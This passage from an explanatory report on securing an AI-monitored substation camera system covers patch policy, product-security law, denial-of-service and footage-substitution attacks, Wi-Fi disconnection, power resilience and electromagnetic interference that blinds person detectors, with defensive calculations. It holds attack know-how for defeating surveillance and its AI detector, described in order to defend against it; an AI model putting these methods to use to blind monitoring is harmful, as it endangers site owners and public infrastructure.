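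Owners need deadlines for installing updates. A reasonable policy might allow two days when attackers are already using a flaw in a device they can reach, 14 days for other critical flaws, and until the next maintenance visit for the rest. If the owner cannot meet the two-day deadline, the device should come off the Internet until it is updated. Updating takes staff time and briefly interrupts each camera's video, so crews should update neighboring cameras one at a time and confirm the settings afterward. Some devices will never get a fix. IC3, the FBI's Internet crime center, listed flaws in cameras that manufacturers no longer support, and owners need to replace those cameras or strictly isolate them.

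AI is likely to make long deadlines more dangerous. Once a manufacturer publishes an update, an attacker can compare it with the old version to find the flaw it fixed, and a model that reads code quickly can speed up that work. In an American government contest that ended in August 2025, automated systems found 54 flaws that the organizers had planted in software and repaired 43 of them. Defenders benefit from the same ability, but only after the manufacturer issues a repair and the owner installs it. The 2026 camera intrusions did not depend on such speed, since Dahua owners had almost five years to fix the 2021 flaws and GeoVision's warning was about seven months old.

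### Alerts when settings change

The owner can keep an approved copy of every camera's settings, zones and alert rules on a separate computer and compare it with the current versions. Any unapproved change should mark the feed as unverified. InternetUA's *Хакери перетворюють звичайні веб-камери на інструмент військової розвідки* (2026) describes an Israeli poultry farmer whom this would have helped. The farmer discovered a break-in only because the camera's language had switched to Arabic, a change that a more careful intruder would have avoided.

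The comparison has to run often. If it runs every τ minutes and an intruder changes a setting for d minutes, with d shorter than τ, the chance of catching the change is

P = d / τ

If somebody disables a detection zone for ten minutes, an hourly check has a one-in-six chance of catching it. To meet the substation's ten-second limit, the system has to check every few seconds or have each device report changes immediately. Doing both is safer, because an intruder may be able to suppress the device's own report.

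The software for this may be cheap, but maintenance will cause false alarms unless crews register changes in advance. An intruder who controls the firmware can also make the camera report the approved settings while it uses others. The AI server can partly counter this by measuring the resolution and frame rate of the video it receives.

### Product-security law

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act applies to hardware and software that connect to a device or network. It also covers a manufacturer's remote processing if the product can't work without it, which may include a camera's cloud service. Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to report flaws that attackers are actively using. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a fuller notice within 72 hours.

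The main requirements apply from December 11, 2027. Manufacturers will have to sell products with secure default settings and no known exploitable flaws, and provide security updates for a support period that is normally at least five years. Products already on the market by then are exempt from these requirements unless they are substantially modified later, but the reporting duty still covers them.

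Two narrower sets of rules are already in force. Since August 2025, the EU has imposed security requirements on wireless devices that connect to the Internet, but these do not cover purely wired cameras such as the substation's. Since April 2024, Britain has banned universal default passwords on consumer connected products and required manufacturers to state how long they will provide security updates.

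A 2018 US law bars federal agencies from buying certain Dahua equipment, as Antoniuk notes. Such a ban can reduce the risk from a supplier the government distrusts, but permitted cameras can still be insecure, as the Honeywell flaw shows.

These product rules mostly bind manufacturers and sellers, so an owner can buy a compliant camera and then leave it unpatched for years. A substation owner buying cameras before December 2027 can write the Act's later requirements into the purchase contract, including the length of support and a deadline for security fixes.

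## Keeping video flowing when the network is attacked

An attacker can stop the substation's video without guessing a password or changing a setting. Each camera needs enough bandwidth, a recorder that can keep up and a session that stays open, and an attacker who takes away any one of these causes a denial of service. Kalbo and colleagues point out that such an attack is a nuisance on most connected devices, but on a surveillance system it lets the attacker turn off video feeds at will.

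### Floods

The crudest attack floods a link with more traffic than it can carry. Suppose the 12 cameras each send 4 megabits a second, 48 in total, over a server link that carries 100. If a hidden device adds another 80, the total is 128, and the switch has to discard at least 28, some of which will be video. Even light losses matter because every group of pictures depends on its complete frame. If a complete frame takes 100 packets and the switch loses 1 percent of packets at random, only about 37 percent of complete frames arrive whole (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37).

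A flood can also exhaust a device before it fills the link. *A Framework for Detection and Classification of Attacks on Surveillance Cameras* (2025) describes attackers who start many connections and never complete them, or who send packets that need no connection but that the camera still has to process. Either way, the camera slows down or stops responding.

An attack that overloads the AI server can delay video without losing any of it. If the cameras send 120 frames a second and the attack reduces the server's capacity to 90, the queue grows by 30 frames every second. After 40 seconds, 1,200 frames are waiting and the model is 10 seconds behind the scene. Its detections are still correct, but they arrive too late to meet the substation's ten-second limit.

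### The Forescout laboratory attacks

Interfering with the messages that control a session takes much less traffic. In 2019, dos Santos and colleagues at the security company Forescout demonstrated this in a laboratory, using a small computer that could intercept and alter traffic between one camera and a recorder.

Before any video flows, the recorder sends the camera several requests and waits for a reply to each. When the researchers discarded one request, the recorder kept repeating it and the video never started. Changing the camera's reply from success to refusal had a similar effect. They could also change the port number, which specifies where on the recorder the camera should send its video. The camera then sent video to one port while the recorder listened on another, so no picture appeared even though the camera was working.

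The researchers could also end a session that was already running. A camera closes a session if it receives nothing from the recorder for a set time, so the recorder regularly sends a message to keep it open. When the researchers discarded that message, the camera stopped sending video, and when they replaced it with a request to end the session, the video stopped immediately.

Flooding the recorder with video packets could freeze the picture or display the attacker's stream, as described earlier. Sometimes the attacker's stream and the camera's interfered with each other instead, and the screen turned green.

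To substitute footage, the researchers recorded some of the camera's video and ended the session. When the recorder requested a new session, they changed the port number so that the live video went elsewhere, and sent their recording to the port where the recorder was listening. They had to start sending it quickly, because the recorder soon tries to reconnect if it receives nothing.

The camera required a login, but the login did not protect the messages that followed. The study is weaker evidence of how often these attacks would work, because neither it nor *Rise of the Machines*, Forescout's own report on the work, gives a success rate. The Forescout report also lists three cameras rather than one.

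Newer cameras resist these attacks only if someone has turned on their protections. Forescout found that some devices in its laboratory could not encrypt their video streams and that the rest did not suggest encryption by default. If the camera and recorder authenticate every control message and video packet, they can reject altered messages and footage sent from the attacker's computer. The attacker can still cause an outage by discarding packets, but an outage is easier to detect than false footage.

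### Forced Wi-Fi disconnection and jamming

The substation's cameras use cables, but many homes and small businesses have Wi-Fi cameras. A device that leaves a Wi-Fi network normally sends a short disconnection message. Older versions of Wi-Fi do not check who sent it, so anyone within radio range can forge one in the camera's name. *On the Robustness of Wi-Fi Deauthentication Countermeasures* (Schepers, Ranganathan and Vanhoef, 2022) notes that the equipment costs less than $10.

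WPA, WPA2 and WPA3 are successive generations of Wi-Fi security. Protected management frames, an addition to the Wi-Fi standard, let devices detect forged disconnection messages. In *A Software-Defined Testbed for Quantifying Deauthentication Resilience in Modern Wi-Fi Networks*, Carbajal and Akbarfam (2026) tested five security settings with three devices, repeating each test five times.

| Setting | Devices disconnected | Median time |
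|---|---|---|
| No security | 100% | 0.221 seconds |
| WPA | 100% | 0.242 seconds |
| WPA2 without protected management frames | 100% | 0.277 seconds |
| WPA2 with protected management frames | 0% | None disconnected |
| WPA3, which requires them | 0% | None disconnected |

The attack failed in all fifteen attempts, but if the attempts were independent, a success rate as high as 18 percent would still be consistent with that result. There is good reason to expect a rate of zero, though, because the attacker does not have the key needed to forge a valid message.

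Schepers and colleagues found flaws in the standard and in widely used software that let them disconnect devices even from networks with protected management frames. A device that is still connecting has no key yet, so it may accept a forged disconnection message. An attacker can also forge a beacon, the announcement an access point broadcasts about itself, with impossible settings that make some devices disconnect. Since an update in December 2020, WPA3 has included a way for connected devices to detect forged beacons, according to the Wi-Fi Alliance, the industry group that certifies Wi-Fi products.

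New equipment is better protected because the Wi-Fi Alliance requires protected management frames in all newly certified devices and has required WPA3 since July 2020. But older equipment lasts a long time. *In Numeris Veritas* (Kampourakis, Smiliotopoulos and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,087 Wi-Fi networks at industrial sites and found WPA3 on only 1.9 percent. WPA2, which makes protected management frames optional, was on 73.9 percent, and the other 14.1 percent used WPA, something even older, or no security. The researchers found the networks by searching a public database for names containing words such as "plant" or "Siemens", so the percentages may not represent industry as a whole.

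Buying a new access point may not protect an old camera. CableLabs' *Wi-Fi 7 and WPA3 Security Compatibility* (2026) explains that the latest access points have a compatibility mode in which older devices still connect with WPA2. The owner has to check which protection each camera is using.

BSI's *Wireless surveillance camera denial of service* calls switching to wired cameras the only real remedy for forced disconnection. The 2026 tests show that wireless cameras can also withstand ordinary forged messages. The advice is still sound for a site that needs a firm guarantee, partly because authentication does not stop a jammer, which drowns out the camera's signal with radio noise instead of forging messages.

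*Signal Jammers Silence Store Alarms Ahead of Holidays, Security Experts Say*, an article in the jewelry trade magazine JCK, reports that sophisticated gangs increasingly use jammers that block cellular signals. The article is about store alarms rather than cameras, but a camera system that sends its alerts over a cellular link has the same weakness.

### What a detector does with bad video

In *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks Against Video Anomaly Detection Systems*, Mumcu, Doshi and Yilmaz (2022) studied how network attacks affect models that detect unusual events. They began with one Amazon Blink camera that sent video to a phone app over Wi-Fi. When they restricted the camera's bandwidth, the video slowed down and lost resolution. When they forced the camera off the network, the picture froze, then fast-forwarded to catch up after the camera reconnected.

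The researchers then simulated these effects in two public collections of test video, Avenue and ShanghaiTech, and ran three detectors on them. In the main test, a disturbance of 500 frames, or about 17 seconds, began at a random point in each video. The video ran slowly for a third of that time, froze for a sixth and played too fast for the remaining half. The researchers measured performance by AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random abnormal frame higher than a random normal one, which would be 0.5 for guessing.

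| Detector | Test video | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|
| FFPN | Avenue | 0.85 | 0.684 |
| FFPN | ShanghaiTech | 0.728 | 0.55 |
| MNAD | Avenue | 0.885 | 0.74 |
| MOVAD | Avenue | 0.887 | 0.77 |

FFPN and MNAD compare each frame with a prediction or reconstruction of it and treat a large difference as a sign of an unusual event. Slow and fast video both increased the difference and caused false alarms. A frozen picture is easy to predict, so it looked normal. In one Avenue video, Mumcu and colleagues extended the freeze to cover an unusual event, and the score no longer dropped when the event occurred.

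Repeating frames too subtly for a viewer to notice still reduced FFPN's AUC on Avenue, from 0.85 to 0.81 with one repeated frame in every ten and to 0.795 with two. An attacker would need access to the video stream to do this.

The experiment did not run a live attack against a working detector, and it used only one camera to learn what an attack looks like. Newer models may cope better with slow or blurred video, but they won't cope better with a freeze that hides the intruder completely.

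Unlike these anomaly detectors, the substation's person detector reports nobody present when frames are missing or when it receives an old picture of an empty strip. It may do the same with a green or smeared picture if nothing in it resembles a person.

When video stops arriving, the list of alerts is as empty as on a quiet night, so the management software should also show how much video the model has analyzed. At 10 frames a second, "0 people in 3,000 frames" means five quiet minutes, while "0 people in 0 frames" means five minutes without video. The frame count should exclude frames that the decoder repeated to fill gaps.

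Watching the model's output is a poor substitute for measuring the feed, because the output can look normal when frames are late or missing. In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026) delayed or discarded frames inside the software of small self-driving vehicles. The frame rate fell by about 75 percent, but steering differed from normal by less than 0.1, compared with 0.72 when they altered the steering commands directly. The vehicles were moving slowly along a marked track, so a slightly old picture was probably still a good guide. At the substation, an old picture of an empty strip would also produce normal-looking output. In a few runs, missing frames triggered a timeout and started an emergency procedure, and a camera system needs the same kind of response.

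### Keeping the video moving

Cameras and recorders should authenticate both the session and the video, using the TLS and SRTP protections described earlier. The recorder must also check the camera's certificate, the digital document that identifies it. Kalbo and colleagues warn that some servers accept certificates that devices signed themselves, because this makes it easier to support many brands. An attacker can also make one, so the owner should issue the certificates and set the recorder to reject all others.

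Network monitoring can detect some interference with sessions. In its laboratory, the vendor Forescout demonstrated its own monitoring product raising alerts when a session's port changed or an unknown machine sent video to the recorder, but it did not give a false alarm rate. Forescout also recommends an alert when somebody shuts down a stream, although maintenance can cause that as well.

Wired links prevent forced Wi-Fi disconnection and make radio jamming much harder, though an intruder can still cut a cable. Where cameras must use Wi-Fi, the owner should set the access point to require protected management frames, not just allow them. Cameras that lack the feature will then fail to connect, so the owner will know which ones to replace. BSI also recommends an alert for unusual numbers of disconnection messages, since a sustained attack needs so many that they are easy to notice.

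Reserved bandwidth limits the damage from a flood of traffic inside the site. If the substation's switch caps each camera's port at 8 megabits a second, all 12 together can send no more than 96, which fits on the server's link. The owner also needs to turn off unused ports and check that the cap is high enough for the extra data cameras send when a scene is busy.

A traffic cap inside the site cannot stop a flood from the Internet, because that traffic fills the incoming link before the site's equipment can filter it. Alerts need a second path, such as a cellular link from a different provider, so that an attacker has to flood one link and jam the other to block them. A second switch helps if neighboring cameras connect to different switches, because every stretch of fence then keeps some coverage when one switch fails. The two switches need power from separate circuits, or one tripped breaker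 will shut down both.

Recording inside the camera preserves video that cannot reach the recorder. At 4 megabits a second, a 128-gigabyte memory card holds about three days of video, although an intruder who takes the camera also takes the recording. When the connection returns, the server can fetch the missing video and run the model on it. The alert will be too late to meet the ten-second limit, but the operator will still learn that somebody entered.

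### Heartbeats and frame age

A heartbeat is a short message that a device sends at regular intervals to show it is still working. At the substation, the AI server could send one to the control room every second. The control room's software has to raise the alarm when heartbeats stop, because a site that has lost its connection cannot report the loss. Each message needs a digital signature and a number that is never reused, so an attacker cannot forge a message or replay an old one.

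The program that runs the model should send the heartbeat, because another program may keep reporting that the server is on after the model has crashed. Each heartbeat should include, for each camera, the number of new frames analyzed and the age of the latest one.

Frame age is the time since the camera captured the frame. Measuring it reveals growing delays that a simple check for gaps misses. If congestion makes video play at half speed, frames keep arriving, but their age grows by half a second every second, so after eight seconds the picture is four seconds old.

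Checking frame numbers and capture times is more reliable than looking for identical pictures, because compression can make successive pictures of a still scene identical. However, checking capture times depends on the camera's clock and time stamps being trustworthy. An attacker who can put new time stamps on old footage will pass this check, so it cannot replace proof that the video is genuine.

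### Choosing a timeout

A timeout is how long the system waits for new video before it marks a feed as unverified. If it is too short, the operator gets a warning for every small network fault, but if it is too long, an intruder can cross during an outage that triggers no warning.

Suppose an intruder has to cross 20 meters of ground in view of one camera. Somebody running at 4 meters a second is visible for five seconds. The alert rule needs 10 frames that show a person, which takes one second at 10 frames a second. If T is the crossing time and m is the amount of video the rule needs, the timeout τ must satisfy

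τ ≤ T − m = 5 − 1 = 4 seconds

If a warning takes two seconds to reach the operator, it arrives within six seconds, inside the ten-second limit.

The owner then needs a record of ordinary faults. Suppose a camera has 600 brief gaps a month, with an average length of half a second, and that longer gaps become rarer exponentially. The expected number longer than τ is

N(τ) = 600 × e^(−τ / 0.5)

| Timeout | Warnings per camera per month from brief faults | Video left from a five-second crossing |
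|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 81 | 4 seconds |
| 2 seconds | 11 | 3 seconds |
| 3 seconds | 1.5 | 2 seconds |
| 3.5 seconds | 0.55 | 1.5 seconds |
| 4 seconds | 0.2 | 1 second |
| 10 seconds | Almost none | None |

The last column is calculated for the longest outage that triggers no warning. The substation's guarantee allows one false warning per camera per month, which requires a timeout of at least 3.2 seconds. Any timeout from 3.2 to 4 seconds works, and 3.5 leaves a margin on both sides. The whole site would then produce about seven false warnings a month.

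An attacker who knows the timeout could interrupt the video for three seconds, let it return for a fraction of a second and interrupt it again. To detect this, the system should add up the missing time and warn when more than 3.5 seconds of video are missing from any five-second period. The alert rule must also count frames that are not consecutive. After a warning, the feed should stay unverified until the model has had time to adjust to the returning picture.

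Sometimes no timeout is both long enough to limit false warnings and short enough to warn the owner before an intruder has crossed. If the average gap were one second instead of half a second, the limit on false warnings would require a timeout of 6.4 seconds, and the runner would have crossed by then. The owner would have to repair the connection or add a camera that keeps the intruder in view for longer. Real faults may also cause more long gaps than this formula predicts, so the owner should replace the invented figures with at least a month of the site's own records.

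## Protecting the power supply and the camera's wiring

A frame-age alarm alerts the operator within seconds of a camera stopping, but it cannot restore power. The example substation runs on a single circuit, so an intruder who reaches one breaker can leave the site unmonitored for at least the hour it takes someone to drive there.

### Finding out what shares a circuit

The most reliable way to find such dependencies is to switch off each breaker in turn during a planned visit and note what stops. Wiring diagrams often omit later additions.

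| What loses power | What stops | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| One camera | Video of one area | The other 11 cameras |
| Separate infrared lamps | A usable picture at night | All 12 cameras, sending dark video |
| The switch | All 12 cameras | The server, with no video to analyze |
| The AI server | Detection and alerts | Cameras and recorder |
| The Internet gateway | Contact with the control room | Detection and recording on site |
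| The shared circuit | Everything | Nothing |

The lamps, like the cameras, need battery power. If only the cameras have it, a power cut at night leaves 12 cameras sending live, genuine video that is too dark for the person detector to find anyone. However, running the lamps from a battery may remove the mains-frequency flicker that can serve as evidence of when a video was recorded.

Power over Ethernet sends electricity down the same cable that carries a camera's video. This saves wiring and lets one battery at the switch keep every camera running, but it also makes the switch a common point of failure. If the switch restarts, all 12 cameras restart too, and the model has no usable picture until the cameras have started up and the model has adjusted. Many switches also let an administrator turn off the power to a single port. This is useful for restarting a stuck camera, but an intruder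 who has the password can use it to shut a camera off.

A working switch can still run short of power. Suppose it can supply 100 W to its ports, and the substation's 12 cameras each draw 7 W by day and 10 W at night, when their built-in lamps are on. The total rises from 84 W to 120 W at dusk, and a typical switch would then cut off the two cameras on the lowest-priority ports every evening. The owner needs a switch with a larger supply, and should still give the perimeter cameras a higher priority than the two that watch the transformers.

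### Sizing the battery

The energy a battery must deliver is the load multiplied by the time it must run. Twelve cameras at 10 W each and a switch that uses 40 W itself draw 160 W in total. Adding a 400 W AI server raises the load to 560 W.

| Equipment on the battery | Load | Energy for four hours |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras and switch | 160 W | 640 Wh |
| Cameras, switch and AI server | 560 W | 2,240 Wh |

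The smaller battery keeps the cameras filming, but no model analyzes the video. Both figures leave out the recorder and the gateway. If those use 50 W together, they add 200 Wh. The gateway needs backup power because no alert can leave the site without it.

The battery must store more than the calculated energy. If conversion wastes 15 percent of the energy and the owner keeps 20 percent of the charge in reserve, the battery needs 1 / (0.85 × 0.80), or about 1.47, times the calculated energy. That raises 640 Wh to about 940 Wh and 2,240 Wh to about 3,300 Wh. Batteries also lose capacity with age. One that lasted four hours when new will last three after losing a quarter of its capacity, so the owner should run the site on battery power once a year and time how long it lasts.

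Four hours of battery power would give a crew time to make the one-hour drive and start a repair. An intruder who knows how long the battery lasts can cut the power and wait, so the operator should send somebody when the mains fails rather than when the battery is nearly empty. The control room needs to see how much battery time remains. The battery should take over without a gap, since even a short interruption can restart the cameras. It should not be kept in the same unlocked cabinet as the breaker.

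### A smaller detector for power cuts

The server accounts for most of the load, so a smaller detector can save more energy than any change to the cameras. If a small computer runs a compact person detector on 25 W as a fallback, the cameras, switch and detector together need 185 W. Over four hours that is 740 Wh, a third of what the full system needs. The same 740 Wh would run the full system for about 80 minutes.

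The owner could also run the server for the first half hour and the fallback for the remaining three and a half hours, which takes about 930 Wh (560 × 0.5 + 185 × 3.5). This gives the best detection just after the power fails, when an intruder who cut it is likely to enter, but it does not help against one who waits more than half an hour.

A compact model will usually miss more people, especially distant ones. If it catches only 85 percent of entries, the substation no longer meets its 95 percent guarantee, so the owner should state a separate guarantee for power cuts and test it with the mains switched off. If the model catches all of 19 staged entries, the owner can claim a detection rate of at least 85 percent with 95 percent confidence (0.85¹⁹ ≈ 0.046). The operator's screen should show which detector is running.

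Analyzing fewer frames a second saves energy but delays alerts. The alert rule needs 10 frames that show a person, which takes two seconds at 5 frames a second instead of one second at 10. For somebody who crosses in five seconds, the longest safe timeout falls from four seconds to three, which is below the 3.2 seconds needed to keep false warnings to one per camera a month. The owner would have to accept either more false warnings during power cuts or, by setting the rule to trigger on fewer frames, more false alarms.

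### Interference through a shared ground wire

An attacker can also damage the picture by sending interference through the power wiring. Every device keeps running, and frames still arrive on time from the right camera. Jiang, Ji and colleagues demonstrated this with surveillance cameras in *PowerRadio* (2024), presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2025.

The attack starts at the ground wire, the safety conductor that links the sockets in a building. The attacker applies a rapidly varying signal to it, for example at an outdoor socket, and the wire carries the signal to the camera. A voltage regulator does not stop the attack because it steadies the voltage between the supply wire and ground, which the signal does not noticeably change. Circuit breakers do not stop it either, because they respond to excess current and the attack needs very little current.

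Near the camera, the ground wire runs beside the wire that carries the analog video signal and acts as a small antenna. Some of the disturbance crosses to the signal wire through stray capacitance, the weak electrical coupling between conductors that lie close together. The receiving circuit reads the video as the difference between two conductors. If v is the true signal, n is the disturbance, and the two conductors pick up fractions a and b of it, a simplified version of the reading is

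(v + a n) − b n = v + (a − b) n

When the conductors are perfectly matched, a equals b and the disturbance cancels, but real circuits never match perfectly because components differ slightly and the board layout is uneven. If a is 0.50 and b is 0.48, 2 percent of the disturbance remains. This can still be large compared with the video signal if the original disturbance was much stronger, and it appears as stripes in the picture.

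The researchers tested eight analog high-definition cameras sold under the Hikvision, Dahua, Panasonic, Samsung and Sony brands. Each camera filmed an experimenter entering a room during the attack, and two models then analyzed the frames. YOLOv8, a widely used object detector, missed the person in every frame from six cameras, in 93.1 percent of frames from the seventh and in 75.5 percent from the eighth. Facenet, a face detector, failed in 59.7 to 99.0 percent of frames, depending on the camera. The Panasonic camera did best with both models. It has adaptive noise reduction, which made deep stripes harder to produce.

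Whether such failures hide an intruder depends on how many detections the alert rule requires. Somebody who crosses the substation's strip in five seconds appears in 50 frames. If the detector misses the person in 75.5 percent of them, it still registers about 12 detections, just enough to trigger an alert under a rule that requires 10. If it misses 93.1 percent, it registers only three or four, and no alert goes out.

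The attack worked almost as well over 15 meters of wiring as over half a meter, but for safety the researchers used a test rig with its own power source rather than a live grid. They tested the effect of circuit breakers and of sockets in different rooms using a microphone instead of a camera. The injected speech remained intelligible, which suggests that the signal gets through but does not show how badly a camera's picture would suffer.

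None of the eight was an Ethernet-powered network camera like the substation's. A network camera digitizes its picture inside the housing, so it has no long analog video cable to pick up the disturbance. The microphone tests give some reason to expect this to help, because models with shorter analog wires resisted the attack better. But those tests don't show how well network cameras would resist it, and network cameras still have short analog connections of their own.

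### Radio interference with the image sensor

An attacker can also send interference through the air. Köhler, Baker and Martinovic (2021), in *Signal Injection Attacks against CCD Image Sensors*, studied CCD sensors, an older type that passes the charge from every pixel through one shared measuring circuit. With an antenna 3 centimeters from the camera, they could brighten individual pixels. They also added a conference banner to the picture, and Google's image-recognition service could read it. The attacker can only brighten pixels, and needs access to the camera's output to align the added pattern with the frame.

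The same test had no effect on two cameras with CMOS sensors, one of them a surveillance dome. CMOS sensors measure the charge at each pixel and are now far more common. Later studies found that other kinds of interference do affect CMOS sensors, a possibility Köhler and colleagues had left open.

In *GlitchHiker*, Jiang, Ji and colleagues (2023) disturbed the short link between a CMOS sensor and the chip that assembles the picture. The sensor sends its picture row by row, and the color filters over the pixels alternate between blue-green rows and green-red rows. When interference corrupts a row, the receiving chip detects the error and discards the row, and the next one takes its place. From there on, the chip reads each row with the wrong color pattern, so green becomes red or blue and the picture turns purple. Losing another row restores the correct pattern, which leaves a purple band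 between the two missing rows.

The researchers produced such bands on eight camera systems, including a home security camera and an access-control camera, without opening the sealed ones. They then showed 100 street images to cameras under attack and ran four object detectors on the results. Depending on the detector, the attack succeeded on 82.7 to 98.5 percent of images. With face detectors, the highest rate was 80.4 percent. The danger from intruders is smaller than these rates suggest, because an attack counted as successful if the detector missed, invented or mislabeled any object. An intruder needs the detector to keep missing one particular person from frame to frame.

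Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Impacts of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Object Detection*, photographed traffic from a bridge, taking 94 pairs of pictures, each pair with one picture taken under interference and one without. They tested three detectors, first as supplied and then after further training on the undisturbed pictures. They measured mean average precision, which combines how many objects a detector finds, how many of its detections are right and how well its boxes fit.

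| Detector | As supplied: normal | As supplied: attacked | After training: normal | After training: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 16.0% | 10.9% | 67.6% | 50.5% |
| YOLOv8 | 26.9% | 21.0% | 68.0% | 31.1% |
| Co-DETR | 31.6% | 26.8% | 90.3% | 88.4% |

After training, interference made YOLOv8 miss 38 people and Co-DETR only five. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Co-DETR's transformer design makes it more robust. They may be right, but as supplied, before this training, its performance fell almost as much as that of the other two detectors. The undisturbed and attacked pictures came in nearly identical pairs, so the trained Co-DETR may partly have learned these particular scenes. This evidence alone is not enough to justify choosing a detector for its resistance to interference.

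On the small computer used in *GlitchHiker*, the receiving chip sets an error flag whenever it discards a row. A camera could easily count these flags and mark its own feed as unverified. However, the flags would not detect interference that changes the picture without losing data. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) produced translucent colored bands this way in *Rainbow Artifacts from Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*, probably by disturbing the pixel signals before the sensor digitized them. The bands reduced recall by 16 to 21 percentage points for four versions of YOLO and by less than five points for two other detectors. A digital signature would not reveal the bands, because the camera would sign the already damaged picture.

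### How close an attacker has to be

All these results come from very short distances. The probe for the traffic pictures was about 2 centimeters from the camera's internal cable, and the antenna for the rainbow bands was about 5 centimeters away. Köhler and colleagues saw no substantial effect at 50 centimeters with the low power they used. *GlitchHiker* reports a maximum distance of 30 centimeters, but in its comparison of different cameras, the home security camera had to be within 3.2 centimeters and the access-control camera within 1.5.

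More power extends the range, but the power needed rises faster than the distance. In open space, doubling the distance takes about four times the power, so going from 5 centimeters to 5 meters would take about 10,000 times as much. This is a rough estimate, because the rule is inaccurate as close to an antenna as 5 centimeters and a directional antenna wastes less power.

Jiang, Long and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed more than 80 studies of deliberate interference with electronics. Most of the attacks needed physical access or a position close to the target. A few worked from more than 6 meters away, but the common belief that stronger equipment would extend the range of the others is largely unverified, according to the review. Disrupting a device takes much less knowledge of the target than making it produce a chosen result, and it needs no precise timing. Spoiling a camera's picture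 is therefore far easier than removing one person from it.

Electromagnetic compatibility rules limit accidental interference between products, and researchers have repeatedly disturbed devices that met them. Compliance therefore does not protect a device against deliberate interference.

An attacker with a ladder and a few minutes beside a camera at the substation could cover the lens. Radio interference becomes more attractive if covering the lens would raise an alarm, or if the attacker can hide a small transmitter on the camera and switch it on later. *GlitchHiker* describes a miniature transmitter that cost less than $40 to build, so expense will not deter many people. Power cuts remain the more urgent problem because they require no special knowledge and affect every camera.

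### Protecting the wiring

The cheapest protection against radio interference is distance, so cameras should be mounted out of reach, and crews should check them for unfamiliar objects attached to them. Metal housings and conduit weaken radio signals but do not stop a signal that enters through the ground wire.

At a site with analog cameras, the owner should remove or lock outdoor sockets that intruders can reach. Switching off a socket's breaker is not enough, because it normally leaves the ground wire connected. Replacing analog cameras with network cameras removes the long analog cable. A fiber-optic link protects the signal better because glass does not conduct electrical disturbances, but the camera still needs copper wires for power.

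*PowerRadio* recommends adding a common-mode choke to the camera's analog circuit. The choke is a coil that impedes signals moving in the same direction on both conductors while letting the video through. It also recommends shorter analog wires and more symmetrical circuit boards. The manufacturer would have to make most of these changes. The researchers did not report how well the changes protect a camera. They also designed a detector that senses the disturbance with an extra coil, but tested it only in simulation.

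### Watching the pixels that receive no light

Interference is hard to recognize from the picture alone, because a real scene can contain stripes, bright spots and sudden changes. In *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead look for it in pixels that receive no light from the scene. Many image sensors have these extra pixels under an opaque cover, and the camera uses their readings to set the level it treats as black. Without interference, the readings should contain only a little electrical noise. The sensor reads the covered pixels out along with the rest of each row, so interference strong enough to damage the picture usually disturbs them too.

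Let K be the reading of a shielded pixel. Without an attack, K is just the noise n, and N(x) is the chance that the noise is no higher than x. The rule compares K with a threshold θ:

K > θ: report an attack

K ≤ θ: report nothing

The designer chooses a small tolerated false alarm rate ε and sets θ so that N(θ) = 1 − ε. (The paper prints ε on the right-hand side, which would flag nearly every normal reading, so this is presumably a slip.)

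Suppose an attack raises the reading by δ. It escapes notice in one row if n + δ ≤ θ, which has the probability N(θ − δ). If the attack affects r rows and the noise in each row is independent of the others, the chance of escaping in all of them is

N(θ − δ)ʳ

For example, the shielded pixels might normally read about 16, with the threshold at 22. A weak attack adds 4, so it stays hidden in a row whenever noise alone would have produced a reading of 18 or less. If that happens in 90 percent of rows, the chance that the attack goes undetected over 10 rows is 0.9¹⁰, or 35 percent. The chance falls to 0.5 percent over 50 rows and about 0.003 percent over 100.

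The calculation depends heavily on the rows being independent, but rows can share a source of noise, such as a ripple in the camera's power supply. If the rows in this example rose and fell together in blocks of 10, 100 rows would provide only 10 independent chances to catch the attack, and it would escape 35 percent of the time.

Checking more rows also makes false alarms more likely. One of the tested sensors has 1,944 rows, so a false alarm rate of one in 1,000 per row would flag about 86 percent of normal frames. To flag only 2 percent of normal frames, the rate would have to be about one in 100,000 per row.

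The researchers tested four CMOS sensors in a laboratory. Manufacturers rarely give users access to the shielded pixels, so the researchers imitated them by covering ordinary pixels with opaque material. Comparing single readings with a threshold worked well, but measuring how much the readings varied within a frame worked best overall. Its AUC ranged from 98.0 to 99.6 percent across the four sensors, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

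The equal error rate is the detector's error rate at the threshold where the share of attacked frames it misses equals the share of normal frames it wrongly flags. The paper's abstract gives a figure "as low as 0.027", which is the rate for the sensor with the highest AUC, but the full range was 0.009 to 0.042. The check took just over 0.1 milliseconds per frame on a small computer, so it would add very little to the load on the substation's server or its battery.

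The antenna was between 5 and 20 centimeters away. At 20 centimeters, the attack no longer showed in either the shielded pixels or the picture. At the lowest power settings, the shielded pixels still revealed interference that was barely visible in the picture. These are good results for a check that needs no extra hardware, though covered ordinary pixels may not behave exactly like the real shielded ones.

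The substation's 12 cameras produce about 10.4 million frames a day at 10 frames a second. With an error rate of 2.7 percent, an alert on every flagged frame would give the operator about 280,000 false warnings a day, which is far too many. A better rule would mark a feed as unverified only when the check flags at least eight of the 10 frames in a second. If errors in different frames are independent, this rule catches about 99.8 percent of attacks that last the full second and almost never gives a false warning. It also suits the attack, because an intruder who is visible for 50 frames has to spoil at least 41 of them to stay below the 10 unspoiled frames that trigger an alert.

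Errors in successive frames may not be independent either. Zhang and colleagues calculate that 30 false flags in a row are practically impossible, but a nearby motor or radio could disturb every frame for several seconds. Substations are particularly harsh for this test because high-voltage switches produce strong bursts of interference when they operate. The owner would need to record the shielded pixels through several weeks of normal switching before choosing a threshold.

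The check depends on the manufacturer, which must either build it into the camera or make the readings available. Zhang and colleagues report that a leading sensor manufacturer has confirmed this is feasible. The check would still miss stripes that enter an analog video cable after the picture has left the camera, as in the *PowerRadio* attack. Ordinary switching noise can also set off a warning, which is still useful if the noise has damaged the picture.

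## Noticing a covered, turned or blurred camera

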